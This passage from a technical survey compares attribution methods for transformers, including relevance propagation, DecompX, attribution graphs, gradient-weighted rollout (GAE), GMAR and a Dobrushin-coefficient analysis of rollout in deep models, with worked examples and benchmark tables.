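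In the head's output $O = AV$, $V$ contains the values, which receive the other half through the matching formula. Equal shares have a justification here that does not apply at a skip connection. Achtibat and colleagues derive them from Shapley values with absent factors set to zero. A product is zero unless both factors are present, so the factors share the credit equally. In the sum $a + b$, each term adds its own value regardless of order, so the same calculation gives $a$ to one term and $b$ to the other, as the proportional rule does.

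The researchers compared removal curves for each method. They took the area under the curve when the least relevant parts are removed first and subtracted the area when the most relevant parts are removed first. A larger difference is better, and random scores give a difference near zero. CP-LRP is Ali and colleagues' method.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia |
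|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Rollout did worse than random on both language tasks. For the vision transformer, nearly all of AttnLRP's lead over the original CP-LRP comes from the γ-rule, which reduces noise in linear layers by giving extra weight to terms with the same sign as the sum. With $\gamma = 1$, the scores of 3 and −2 would become

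$$\frac{3+3}{1+3} = 1.5, \qquad \frac{-2}{1+3} = -0.5$$

They still add up to 1, but the cancellation is milder. Because $\gamma$ has to suit the model and dataset, LRP here replaces a chosen attention share with another adjustable number. The new attention rules made more difference for the language models, which didn't use the γ-rule. On questions answered by Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP's top-ranked token was part of the marked answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP.

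*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rule for products is flawed because its result depends on the order of multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4$, a relevance of 24 splits into 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and into 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two. The paper compares two versions of a small attention network without softmax that compute the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79.

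They also measured how well the token scores from several methods correlated with the effect of removing each token from BERT's input. On SST, the correlation was 0.08 for rollout, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. (Their formula for rollout leaves out the identity matrix.) On longer reviews, the two LRP methods were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Holding attention constant helped most in the middle and later layers. This suggests that tracing relevance through more of the model doesn't always make it more accurate. The softmax rule is a linear approximation, and removing a token can change the attention weights far more than it predicts.

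*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that transformer explanations must include relevance for positional information. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that software records for computing gradients, aiming to support any architecture. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules while a model generates text. Holding attention constant also remains in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE, another 2026 method, as sending relevance through the values only.

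*LIG* (2026) replaces these local rules with integrated gradients inside each layer, calculated from a baseline to the layer's real input. It divides the results by the total change in the layer's output, so the contributions sum to one. Because the calculation covers the whole layer, the skip connection needs no separate share. But the scores depend on the baseline, and the division can be unstable when the total change is small.

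### Carrying one vector per input token

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, move forward through the model instead. At every layer, they write the vector at position $i$ as a sum with one part for each input token $k$:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$$

At the input, each position contains only its own token. An attention layer multiplies the parts by its value and output matrices and mixes them according to the attention weights. The skip connection then adds the old part for each token to the new one, vector by vector:

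$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = x_{i \leftarrow k} + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, x_{j \leftarrow k}\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

These vectors determine the balance between the two routes in each entry, and the method never has to express that balance as a share.

GlobEnc and ALTI reduce every vector to a number before combining layers, which discards the vector's direction. Suppose layer 1 has put content from input token A at positions 1 and 2, and content from token B at position 3. In layer 2, the skip connection carries $(3, 0)$ forward at position 1. Attention adds $(-2, 0)$ from position 2 and $(0, 2)$ from position 3, so the new vector at position 1 is $(1, 2)$.

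Measured by length, the three contributions are 3, 2 and 2, so their shares are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. Multiplying by layer 1's table assigns the first two shares to A:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths, multiplied layer by layer | 5/7 = 0.71 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Vectors added first, then measured | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

A's two vectors mostly cancel, leaving $(1, 0)$, but multiplying lengths counts them as if they reinforced each other, which reverses the ranking. ALTI errs in the opposite direction. Both of A's vectors are further from the output than the zero vector is, so ALTI clips their contributions to zero and gives B all the credit.

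DecompX continues through the feed-forward network by replacing each unit's activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the unit's input and output. It multiplies each token's contribution by the slope of that line, so the contributions still add up to the unit's output. But the unit described earlier, which received 2 from the skip vector and −3 from attention, outputs 0, so the slope is 0 and both contributions become 0, even though attention switched the unit off. DecompX also holds the attention weights constant, splits normalisation as Kobayashi and colleagues do, and distributes biases among the tokens using a formula chosen partly because it worked in preliminary tests.

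Finally, the classifier turns each vector into a signed number for every class, and the numbers for a class add up to the model's score for it. If DecompX and LRP hold the same parts constant and treat biases alike, they give identical results, because the network is then a chain of linear maps, and multiplying the chain from either end gives the same product. They also treat activation functions the same way, since LRP passes all of an activation's relevance to its one input, which is equivalent to using the same straight line as DecompX.

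LRP needs one backward pass for each output, while DecompX covers all the classes in one forward pass but stores a vector for each combination of position and input token. For 197 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, that is about 30 million numbers in each layer.

Modarressi and colleagues tested their method, DecompX, on BERT by masking the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how much the predicted class's probability fell, averaged over different masking rates. On SST-2 the average fall was 0.627 for DecompX, 0.416 for ALTI, 0.340 for integrated gradients and 0.307 for GlobEnc. DecompX also came first on the three other datasets, with a smaller lead on question answering (0.453, against 0.381 for integrated gradients).

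Part of this lead comes from including the classifier, which GlobEnc and ALTI leave out. Removing it from DecompX hurt the results more than removing the feed-forward network or the biases did. But even without all three, DecompX did better than a version of GlobEnc that included the feed-forward network. This comparison isolates the effect of carrying vectors between layers, and it is good evidence that multiplying tables of numbers loses information, at least in BERT-sized text classifiers. The researchers lacked the resources to test larger language models.

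### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) apply a similar decomposition to language models but stop at intermediate steps between input and output. They train a replacement for the feed-forward networks that is made of features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The nodes of an attribution graph are the input tokens, the features active on one prompt, and the possible next words. The weight of each connection is the direct effect of one node on another.

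The researchers hold the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor fixed at their values for the prompt, so the effects between features become linear. A connection's weight is then a sum over all the paths between two nodes through skip connections and attention heads. Each step $i$ of a path $p$ has its own matrix $\pi_i$, and the total is

$$J = \sum_p \prod_i \pi_i, \qquad \pi_i = \begin{cases} I & \text{for a skip connection} \\ A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h W_O^h & \text{for attention head } h \end{cases}$$

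This has the same form as rollout's sum over paths, with matrices in place of single numbers. The skip connection has weight one because the model adds the old vector unchanged. Attention's contribution keeps its actual size and direction, so the two need not sum to one. If the value and output matrices of all the heads together multiplied vectors by a gain $g$, and the heads shared one attention pattern, each layer would reduce to the earlier $I + gA$, with rollout as the case $g = 1$.

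Holding the attention weights fixed can leave out the most important part of an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts "Sally" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction but doesn't show that attention went there because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

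The replacement features are another approximation. Error nodes supply the difference between the features' output and the real network's, so the graph adds up exactly, but one can't trace an error node back to the input. In an 18-layer test model, a replacement with 10 million features had a completeness score of 0.80, which roughly means that features and tokens accounted for 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered.

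An exact sum on one prompt also doesn't guarantee correct predictions when something inside the model changes. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the real model. When the researchers changed the vectors inside both the original and replacement models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. They suspect that the fixed normalisation explains much of the error in the size of the effects. Training also takes a lot of computing time, which they estimate at about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a replacement with 5 million features in a model of 9 billion parameters.

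*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) adds the missing attention step to the graphs by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) addresses the same gap with ACC++, a circuit-tracing method meant to identify why each head attends where it does.

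## Gradient-weighted attention with an identity matrix added

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) introduced Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE) in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* as a simpler successor to their relevance-based method. GAE uses only the attention matrices and their gradients, which standard software computes in one backward pass, whereas relevance propagation needs a rule for every kind of operation in a network. Like rollout, GAE adds an identity matrix and multiplies the results across layers, but it first weights the attention by how much it affects the class being explained.

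### Weighting attention by its gradient

For each head, GAE multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class's score $y$ with respect to that weight. It sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

$$\bar A = \text{mean}_h\big(\nabla A^h \odot A^h\big)^+$$

Suppose two heads assign weights of 0.2 and 0.4 to the same pair of tokens, with gradients of 0.05 and −0.03. The products are 0.01 and −0.012. Setting the negative product to zero and then averaging gives 0.005, whereas averaging first would give −0.001. A pair whose combined effect slightly lowers the class score can therefore still get positive credit.

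The table of scores $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it from the bottom of the model upwards:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R = (I + \bar A)\,R$$

In each layer's update, $R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$, the first term represents the skip connection and the second represents what attention adds. After all the layers, $R$ is the product $(I + \bar A_L)\cdots(I + \bar A_1)$. This is rollout without the factors of $1/2$ and with gradient-weighted attention in place of plain attention. The CLS row of $R$ again gives the token scores.

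The gradient makes these scores specific to a class. By the chain rule, which *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) writes out for attention in a proof about very deep image generators,

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is token $j$'s value vector and $g_i$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output at position $i$. The scores for "dog" and "cat" have different gradients $g_i$, so the same attention weight can add to the attribution for one class and not the other.

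Before clipping, the weighted entry $A_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j)$ equals the score that Ali and colleagues' version of LRP gives to the vector a head moves from $j$ to $i$. Their method also uses the gradient to score the skip vector, whereas GAE gives that vector a weight of 1 regardless of its content or the class.

### Cross-attention

In a model with separate text and image tokens, GAE keeps four tables. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ trace text to text and image to image, and start as identity matrices. $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ trace influence between the two and start at zero, because no mixing has happened yet. When text tokens attend to image tokens, the updates are

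$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar R^{tt})^{\top} \bar A\, \bar R^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A\, R^{it}$$

The factor $\bar R^{ii}$ traces each image position back to the original image tokens. The factor $(\bar R^{tt})^{\top}$ passes relevance from a text position to the words already mixed into it. The second update accounts for text information that reaches a word through the image tokens.

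GAE computes $\bar R$ by subtracting the identity from $R$, rescaling each row of the remainder to sum to one, and adding the identity back. Chefer and colleagues explain that multiplying by gradients makes the entries "typically small", and that they want a token's own content and its context to count equally. They correct for this shrinkage relative to the identity only in cross-attention, and the self-attention update adds the small entries without rescaling them.

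### What the original tests showed

Chefer and colleagues tested four models. VisualBERT and LXMERT answer questions about photographs. VisualBERT applies self-attention to text and image together, while LXMERT uses both self-attention and cross-attention. DETR finds objects in images using an encoder and a decoder. The fourth model was a standard vision transformer.

For three of the models, the researchers removed tokens in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better). For DETR, they turned the scores into masks and compared them with the objects' outlines using average precision (higher is better).

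| Test | GAE | Relevance-based method | Last-layer attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, removing image regions | 51.1 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 57.2 |
| LXMERT, removing words | 21.6 | 21.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| VisualBERT, removing image regions | 49.9 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 58.4 |
| VisualBERT, removing words | 31.7 | 33.9 | 36.5 | 40.8 |
| Vision transformer, removing patches | 17.3 | 17.0 | 24.0 | 20.1 |
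| DETR, masks | 13.1 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 0.1 |

GAE roughly matched the relevance-based method in models that rely mostly on self-attention, which suggests that the relevance calculation added little there. GAE's clearest lead was on DETR, in a test of how well the scores locate objects. The test was lenient because the researchers left out small objects and lowered the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.2.

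Rollout did especially badly on LXMERT's words. The area was smaller when the researchers removed the lowest-ranked words first (32.1) than when they removed the highest-ranked words first (39.3), so rollout's ranking was worse than a random one.

In a test of class specificity on the vision transformer, using the gradient of the correct class instead of the predicted class improved the area from 17.3 to 16.7 (lower is better).

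### How small the weighted entries are

The rows of $\bar A$ don't generally sum to one, so the attention share in a row with sum $s$ is again $s/(1+s)$. In GAE, $s$ can take almost any value because it depends on the gradients.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, measured the entries of $\bar A$ in ViT-base, a 12-layer vision transformer, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The mean of the 2.33 billion entries was 0.0000212. With 197 tokens, that gives an average row sum of

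$$197 \times 0.0000212 \approx 0.0042$$

The skip connection's weight of 1 is about 240 times as large, and the attention share is about 0.4%. If every row had this sum, the weight of the paths through 12 layers would divide as follows:

| Attention steps in the path | Rollout | GAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 95.1% |
| One | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Two or more | 99.7% | 0.1% |

If we read these weights as shares, GAE therefore errs in the opposite direction from rollout. The measured attention share in BERT-base was about 19%, but this is only a rough comparison because BERT is a different kind of model and a gradient-weighted entry isn't a share of a vector.

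Individual rows can also differ greatly from the average. The entries of one layer's matrix add up to about 0.82 on average. In the last layer, all of the weight must be in the CLS row, because the classifier reads only CLS and the gradients for every other row are zero. The CLS row's sum there could be close to 1, which would make the two routes nearly equal. The ratio of 240 to 1 therefore describes a typical row but may not hold for the CLS row, which supplies the scores.

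### First-order and higher-order terms

Cui and Fan expand the product for three layers:

$$\begin{aligned}(\bar A_3 + I)(\bar A_2 + I)(\bar A_1 + I) = {}& I + (\bar A_1 + \bar A_2 + \bar A_3) \\ &+ (\bar A_3\bar A_2 + \bar A_3\bar A_1 + \bar A_2\bar A_1) + \bar A_3\bar A_2\bar A_1\end{aligned}$$

The identity term doesn't affect the patches' scores in the CLS row. The first-order terms $\bar A_1 + \bar A_2 + \bar A_3$ come from paths with one attention step, and the higher-order terms come from paths with two or three. When the entries of these matrices are small, their products are much smaller, so the first-order terms dominate.

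To check this, Cui and Fan scored the patches in ViT-base with only the first-order terms and removed tokens in order of score. The resulting curves were nearly identical to GAE's. This test uses the CLS row directly, so it resolves the doubt about averages for ViT-base.

Multiplying the matrices was supposed to trace information through positions that already contain a mixture of tokens, but the first-order terms add up CLS's weighted attention to position $j$ over all the layers as if that position held only input token $j$ at every depth. In the earlier example of "the key to the cabinets", CLS attended to the verb's position, which had taken information from "key" two layers below. Crediting "key" takes two attention steps, so with entries as small as those in ViT-base, GAE would give nearly all the credit to the verb's position.

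An ablation by Chefer and colleagues also suggests that the higher-order terms contribute little by themselves. They replaced the update with $R \leftarrow \bar A R$, which no longer adds the old table to the result. In a stack of self-attention layers, this leaves only the highest-order term, the product of all the weighted matrices. DETR's average precision fell from 13.1 to 0.1. For LXMERT, removing the highest-ranked words first gave the same area as removing the lowest-ranked first, 41.7, so the ranking was uninformative. The identity matters in GAE mainly because it keeps each layer's own contribution in the total.

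Other evidence suggests that a method can work without the multiplication. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) averages the positive gradients of the attention weights over all the layers, without adding an identity matrix or multiplying the layers' matrices together. On a test of locating objects in ImageNet photographs, the overlap with the correct regions was 58.7% for LeGrad, 47.5% for GAE and 40.6% for rollout. LeGrad also did better than GAE when the researchers hid parts of the image. But LeGrad uses a separate prediction from each layer and leaves out the attention weights themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying.

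Cui and Fan also found small entries in LXMERT and DETR, with means of 0.00018 and 0.000003. This is weaker evidence about those models, because GAE rescales some of their tables in cross-attention, a step the expansion above leaves out. DETR also had 1,025 entries of at least 1, out of 26.5 billion, compared with four in ViT-base. Higher-order terms could matter for the images where such entries occur.

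### The three-layer example and its exact answer

Cui and Fan illustrate their argument with a tiny model that takes a CLS token and two patch tokens. It has three single-head attention layers with skip connections, but no projections, normalisation or feed-forward networks. CLS starts as $(0, 0)$ and the patches as $(0.01,\ 0.02)$ and $(0.03,\ 0.01)$. The model's output, 0.0955, is the sum of the two entries in CLS's final vector.

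The first-order terms give the patches 0.0472 and 0.0496, and the higher-order terms add only 0.0010 and 0.0013. Cui and Fan then multiply the inputs by 10,000 while keeping the attention matrices fixed. The first-order terms grow by the same factor, to about 472 and 496, but the second-order terms grow by the square of that factor and the third-order terms by its cube. The higher-order terms now add about 4.8 million and 8.6 million.

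Because the model is linear, one can also calculate exactly how much each patch contributes to the output. The exact contributions are 0.0439 and 0.0516, and their ratio doesn't change when the inputs grow:

| Method | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution | 46% | 54% |
| Ordinary rollout | 53% | 47% |
| First-order terms only | 49% | 51% |
| GAE, original inputs | 49% | 51% |
| GAE, inputs multiplied by 10,000 | 36% | 64% |

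Rollout ranks the patches wrongly because it ignores the size of their vectors. Gradient weighting corrects the ranking, but with large inputs GAE greatly exaggerates the difference between the patches.

Real transformers may not behave this way, because layer normalisation removes most differences in scale before attention, the attention weights would change with the inputs, and a probability can't exceed 1. Cui and Fan present the case only as a possibility and don't report a trained model in which it happens. However, the scale of the output can change without any change in the inputs. *CanopyFormer*, for example, explains the sum of the forest probabilities over a grid of 4,096 cells. Explaining their average instead would divide every weighted entry by 4,096 and give the identity matrix a much larger share, although the model and its predictions would be the same.

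### The objection about units

Cui and Fan also argue that the higher-order terms are meaningless. If a model predicts a length in metres, each weighted entry is a contribution in metres. A product of two entries is in square metres and a product of three is in cubic metres, so the expansion adds lengths to areas and volumes.

As a result, changing the units of the model's output can change how tokens rank. Suppose one token has a first-order score of 0.02 and a second-order score of 0.0001, and another has 0.01 and 0.0004. The first token ranks higher, with a total of 0.0201 against 0.0104. If the output is in centimetres instead of metres, the first-order scores are multiplied by 100 and the second-order scores by 10,000. The totals become 3 and 5, so the second token ranks higher.

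The problem of scale remains even for classifiers, whose scores have no units. Halving all of a classifier's raw scores never changes which class comes first, but it halves the first-order terms and quarters the second-order ones. Explaining a probability instead of a raw score also changes the balance between these terms.

A better reply is to divide every weighted entry by the output. The entries then become fractions of the output, so neither they nor their products have units. In the three-layer example, this gives the patches 48% and 52%, whatever the size of the inputs. The division fails when the output is close to zero, and it doesn't explain why the product of two such fractions should measure a contribution. But it shows that the formula depends on scale because it lacks normalisation, which one can add without giving up the multiplication.

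For ordinary classifiers, the objection matters less than the finding about first-order terms. If higher-order terms are negligible, their units hardly affect the ranking.

### Normalising before or after adding the identity

Rescaling each row of $\bar A$ to sum to one before combining it with the identity also removes the scale. *SkipPLUS* (2024) does this for any table of token-to-token scores, then combines the rescaled table $T$ with the identity as $\tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 T$. The attention share is then one half again, which brings back all the problems of equal weighting.

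*CanopyFormer* adds the identity matrix to the gradient-weighted attention and then rescales each row to sum to one. If a row of the gradient-weighted attention originally sums to $s$, attention makes up $s/(1+s)$ of the rescaled row. For $s = 0.0042$, that share is 0.4%, whereas normalising the attention before adding the identity would make it 50%. Papers call both versions gradient-weighted rollout.

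Normalising the rows before adding the identity matrix gives a layer that barely affects the class score the same influence as one that strongly affects it, because rescaling removes the difference in the size of their gradients. Rows with no positive entries, such as every row except CLS's in the last layer of a vision transformer, can't be rescaled and need a special rule.

*Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* normalises first but replaces the fixed half-and-half split with gradient-based shares. On 10,000 questions about images, these shares gave better removal curves for words than equal shares. The method also beat GAE when words were removed. For image patch removal, the paper claims an improvement only over rollout.

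None of these choices guarantees a faithful map. *CanopyFormer* trains a model so that its gradient-weighted map matches the forest in aerial photographs, which raised the map's average coverage of the forest from 3% to 75%. After this training, removing the quarter of the patches with the highest scores lowered the forest score by 12.1%, while removing random patches lowered it by 33.0%. The map matched the forest better but still did not show what the prediction depended on.

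### Cumulative Asset Holdings

Cui and Fan propose a replacement, Cumulative Asset Holdings, based on integrated gradients. For an image, the path runs from a black baseline image to the real one, and the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two. One can also apply the method to the vectors entering a later layer, using the black image's vectors at that layer as the baseline. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026), an earlier paper by Cui and Fan, describes this approach.

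They compare the output to a fixed amount of money. At the start, the patches own all of it and CLS owns nothing. Each attention block redistributes it, and at the end CLS owns everything. A patch's score is the sum of what it owns before each block:

$$\text{CAH}_i = \sum_l \text{IG}_i^{(l)}$$

Here $\text{IG}_i^{(l)}$ is patch $i$'s integrated-gradients score at the input to block $l$. This avoids the added identity matrix because the integration runs through the actual network, including its skip connections. However, Cui and Fan use 256 steps at each layer, or about 3,000 gradient calculations for a 12-layer model, while GAE uses one backward pass.

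Adding up holdings gives higher scores to patches that keep their share for longer. Suppose two patches each hold half of an output of 1. The first passes its half to CLS in block 1 and the second in block 10. Their scores are 0.5 and 5, although they contributed equally. The sum also attributes everything at a patch's position to that patch at every depth, even though information from other patches mixes into it. GAE's first-order terms have the same weakness.

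The sum may not be necessary either. Cui and Fan introduce it because later CLS vectors contain information from the patches, which makes CLS's credit hard to divide. But by their account, everything before the first block belongs to the patches, so integrated gradients there already attribute the whole output to the patches.

Cui and Fan reject removal tests because these break the relationships between parts of the input. They judge their method only by its attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output they should add up to. A small error shows that the numerical integration is accurate, but not that the right patches received high scores, since dividing the total equally among all the patches would also give zero error.

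They also say that one can't integrate gradients over attention maps, because the maps and the value vectors come from the same features. Others have done so by treating the attention matrix as an intermediate result. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) scored BERT's attention this way in *Self-Attention Attribution* and could remove the heads ranked as unimportant with little loss in performance. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) objects more narrowly that such methods lack a neutral starting point, because the other heads and the skip connections remain active.

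### GMAR: one weight per head

*GMAR* (Gradient-Driven Multi-Head Attention Rollout) uses gradients only to weight the heads. Each head's score is the sum of the absolute gradients of its attention weights (the L1 version) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). Each score is divided by the total over all heads, so the head weights sum to one. The rows of the weighted sum of the heads' attention matrices then also sum to one, so the gradients don't shrink attention relative to the identity matrix. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* also uses one gradient-based weight per head in its class-specific maps.

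Using absolute values loses the sign, so a head whose attention strongly lowers the class score gets as much weight as one that raises it equally strongly. The published algorithm also applies one set of head weights to every layer, although heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection.

GMAR's treatment of the skip connection is unusual as well. With $c$ as its constant for the skip connection and $A_l$ as the weighted attention in layer $l$, the update is

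$$R \leftarrow R A_l + c\,I$$

Adding $cI$ at each layer gives $RA_l + cI$, whereas a skip connection would carry the old table forward and give $RA_l + cR$. Most of the paths are lost as a result. After two layers, the result is $A_1A_2 + cA_2 + cI$, which has no term for attention in layer 1 followed by the skip connection in layer 2. After 24 layers, it has 25 terms, compared with nearly 17 million in rollout.

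The researchers tested GMAR on a large vision transformer they had fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They compared GMAR with rollout and with Grad-CAM, an older method that weights a layer's features by their gradients. Average drop and average increase measure how the model's confidence changes when its input is only the highlighted part of an image. Insertion and deletion measure the area under the probability curve as pixels are added or removed.

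| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher) | Insertion (higher) | Deletion (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 65.8 | 10.75 | 10.09 |
| Rollout | 25.78 | 46.2 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, L1 | 23.93 | 56.1 | 12.15 | 10.62 |
| GMAR, L2 | 22.13 | 55.9 | 12.16 | 10.64 |

Both versions of GMAR beat rollout on all four measures, but Grad-CAM did better than either on average increase and deletion. The experiment changes both the head weights and how the skip connection is handled, so it can't show how much of the improvement over rollout comes from the gradients. It also leaves out a comparison with GAE, which would most directly test whether one weight per head works better than one per attention entry.

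## What repeated multiplication does in deep models

Each multiplication in attention rollout makes the rows of the score table more alike. Row $i$ of the new table is a weighted average of the old table's rows, and an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If the scores for one input token run from 0.1 to 0.5 across the rows, they stay within that range after another layer and are usually closer together. With enough layers, the rows can become almost equal. Every position in the last layer then gets nearly the same attribution, so the scores for CLS are no longer specific to CLS.

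Once the rows are equal, later layers can't change the scores. Suppose that after layer 8 every row is the same list $v$. Any weighted average of copies of $v$ is again $v$, so layers 9 to 12 have no effect, whatever their attention maps look like. In a deep model, rollout may therefore depend almost entirely on the early layers. (Equal rows don't mean equal scores for the input tokens. The list $v$ can be perfectly even, or give everything to a single token.)

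### The Dobrushin coefficient

The usual measure of how far this has gone is the Dobrushin coefficient, half the largest L1 distance between two rows:

$$\kappa(A) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,j} \sum_k |A_{ik} - A_{jk}|$$

$\kappa$ is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when two rows have no overlap. In the first layer of the earlier three-token example, the two most different rows are $(0.1,\ 0.8,\ 0.1)$ and $(0.2,\ 0.45,\ 0.35)$. Their entries differ by 0.1, 0.35 and 0.25, which add up to 0.7, and $\kappa$ is half of that, 0.35.

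The coefficient is useful for deep models because $\kappa(AB) \le \kappa(A)\,\kappa(B)$. One can compute it for each layer separately and multiply the results to get an upper limit for the whole stack. The skip connection raises each layer's limit:

$$\kappa\big((1-\alpha)I + \alpha A\big) \le (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\kappa(A)$$

This holds because the distance between two rows of a mixture of matrices is at most the same mixture of the distances between those rows in each matrix, and any two rows of $I$ have no overlap, so $\kappa(I) = 1$. With equal weighting, the first layer's coefficient rises from 0.35 to 0.675 and the second layer's from 0.4 to 0.7. Their product is 0.47. The true coefficient of the two-layer rollout is 0.43, compared with 0.10 without the skip connection.

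The attention share makes a large difference over many layers. If $\kappa(A)$ is 0.4 in every layer, the upper limits are:

| Attention share | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no skip connection) | 0.00002 | 0.0000000003 |
| 0.5 (rollout) | 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

These are only upper bounds, and the actual coefficient can be much lower. It can be computed exactly in one case, when the rows within each attention matrix are identical. The differences between positions then come only from the identity matrix, so the coefficient of the whole product is $(1-\alpha)^L$, the weight of the direct path through the skip connections.

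### Models that predict age

Biccari and colleagues brought this theory to rollout in their study of transformers that predict age from metabolic measurements. They trained models with 3 to 20 layers on 12,744 people, using 72 measurements per person, and averaged the rollout matrices over the people in the test set. Let $R$ be the average, $v$ its mean row and $n$ the number of tokens. Their main theorem is

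$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \;\le\; 2\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\kappa(R)$$

If $\kappa(R)$ is 0.001, no row differs from $v$ by more than 0.002, summed over its entries. A matrix whose rows all equal $v$ has rank one, so a small coefficient means that rollout is close to rank one. Biccari and colleagues therefore rank the measurements by the column sums of $R$, which are $n$ times the entries of $v$. When the rows agree this closely, the column sums contain nearly all the information in $R$.

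The coefficient fell quickly with depth:

| Layers | 3 | 5 | 11 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ of the averaged rollout | 0.17 | 0.047 | 0.00076 | 0.0000015 |

The models explained between 68.6% and 69.8% of the variance in age at every depth, so rollout coefficients can differ by a factor of more than 100,000 between models that predict age about equally well.

Much of the fall comes from the choice of $\alpha$. Between 3 and 20 layers, the coefficient shrank by an average factor of 0.50 per layer, the same factor that equal weighting would produce if all the attention rows were equal. With an attention share of 0.19, equal attention rows would leave a coefficient of 0.015 after 20 layers, about ten thousand times the measured value. Biccari and colleagues also prove that a single layer with equal weighting has a coefficient of at least $(n-2)/(2(n-1))$, or 0.49 for 72 measurements. The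 measured average of 0.50 per layer is already close to this lower bound.

The column sums did depend on training. In untrained models, $v$ was nearly even, with a total distance of 0.018 from a uniform list, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models. But this doesn't show that high-scoring measurements mattered more to the predictions. Biccari and colleagues compared rollout's ranking with approximate SHAP scores, which estimate each input's Shapley value for the prediction. The two methods shared an average of 50 to 78% of their top six measurements, depending on depth, but the rank correlation over all 72 was close to zero. Rollout's rankings also varied more between training runs than the SHAP rankings did. Biccari and colleagues therefore claim only that rollout describes how attention passes between tokens.

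### When the layer bound is exact

Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, worked out when the bound for a single layer is an equality. Look at the tokens whose attention rows are furthest apart. The bound is exact if and only if at least one such pair $i, j$ satisfies

$$A_{ii} \ge A_{ji} \quad\text{and}\quad A_{jj} \ge A_{ij}$$

This condition means that each of the two tokens attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it. The identity matrix adds weight at $A_{ii}$ and $A_{jj}$. When the condition holds, this extra weight widens the existing gap between a token's attention to itself and the other token's attention to it. Otherwise, it cancels part of that gap.

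Two tokens that attend only to each other give the most extreme case:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12(I + A) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attention rows are completely different, with $\kappa(A) = 1$, but equal weighting makes them identical, so a single layer removes all the difference between the two positions. For a general share $\alpha$, the coefficient here is $|1 - 2\alpha|$, which is 0.6 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and zero only at $\alpha = 1/2$.

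Trained attention rarely looks like this. Rola tested the condition on 512 images or texts per pretrained model, counting each combination of input and layer, once for content tokens alone (patches, words or table columns) and once with special tokens such as CLS included:

| Model | Content tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 100% | 91% |
| DINOv2, base | 99.9% | 84% |
| DINOv2, large | 99.98% | 82% |
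| DeiT-B | 91% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64% | 64% |
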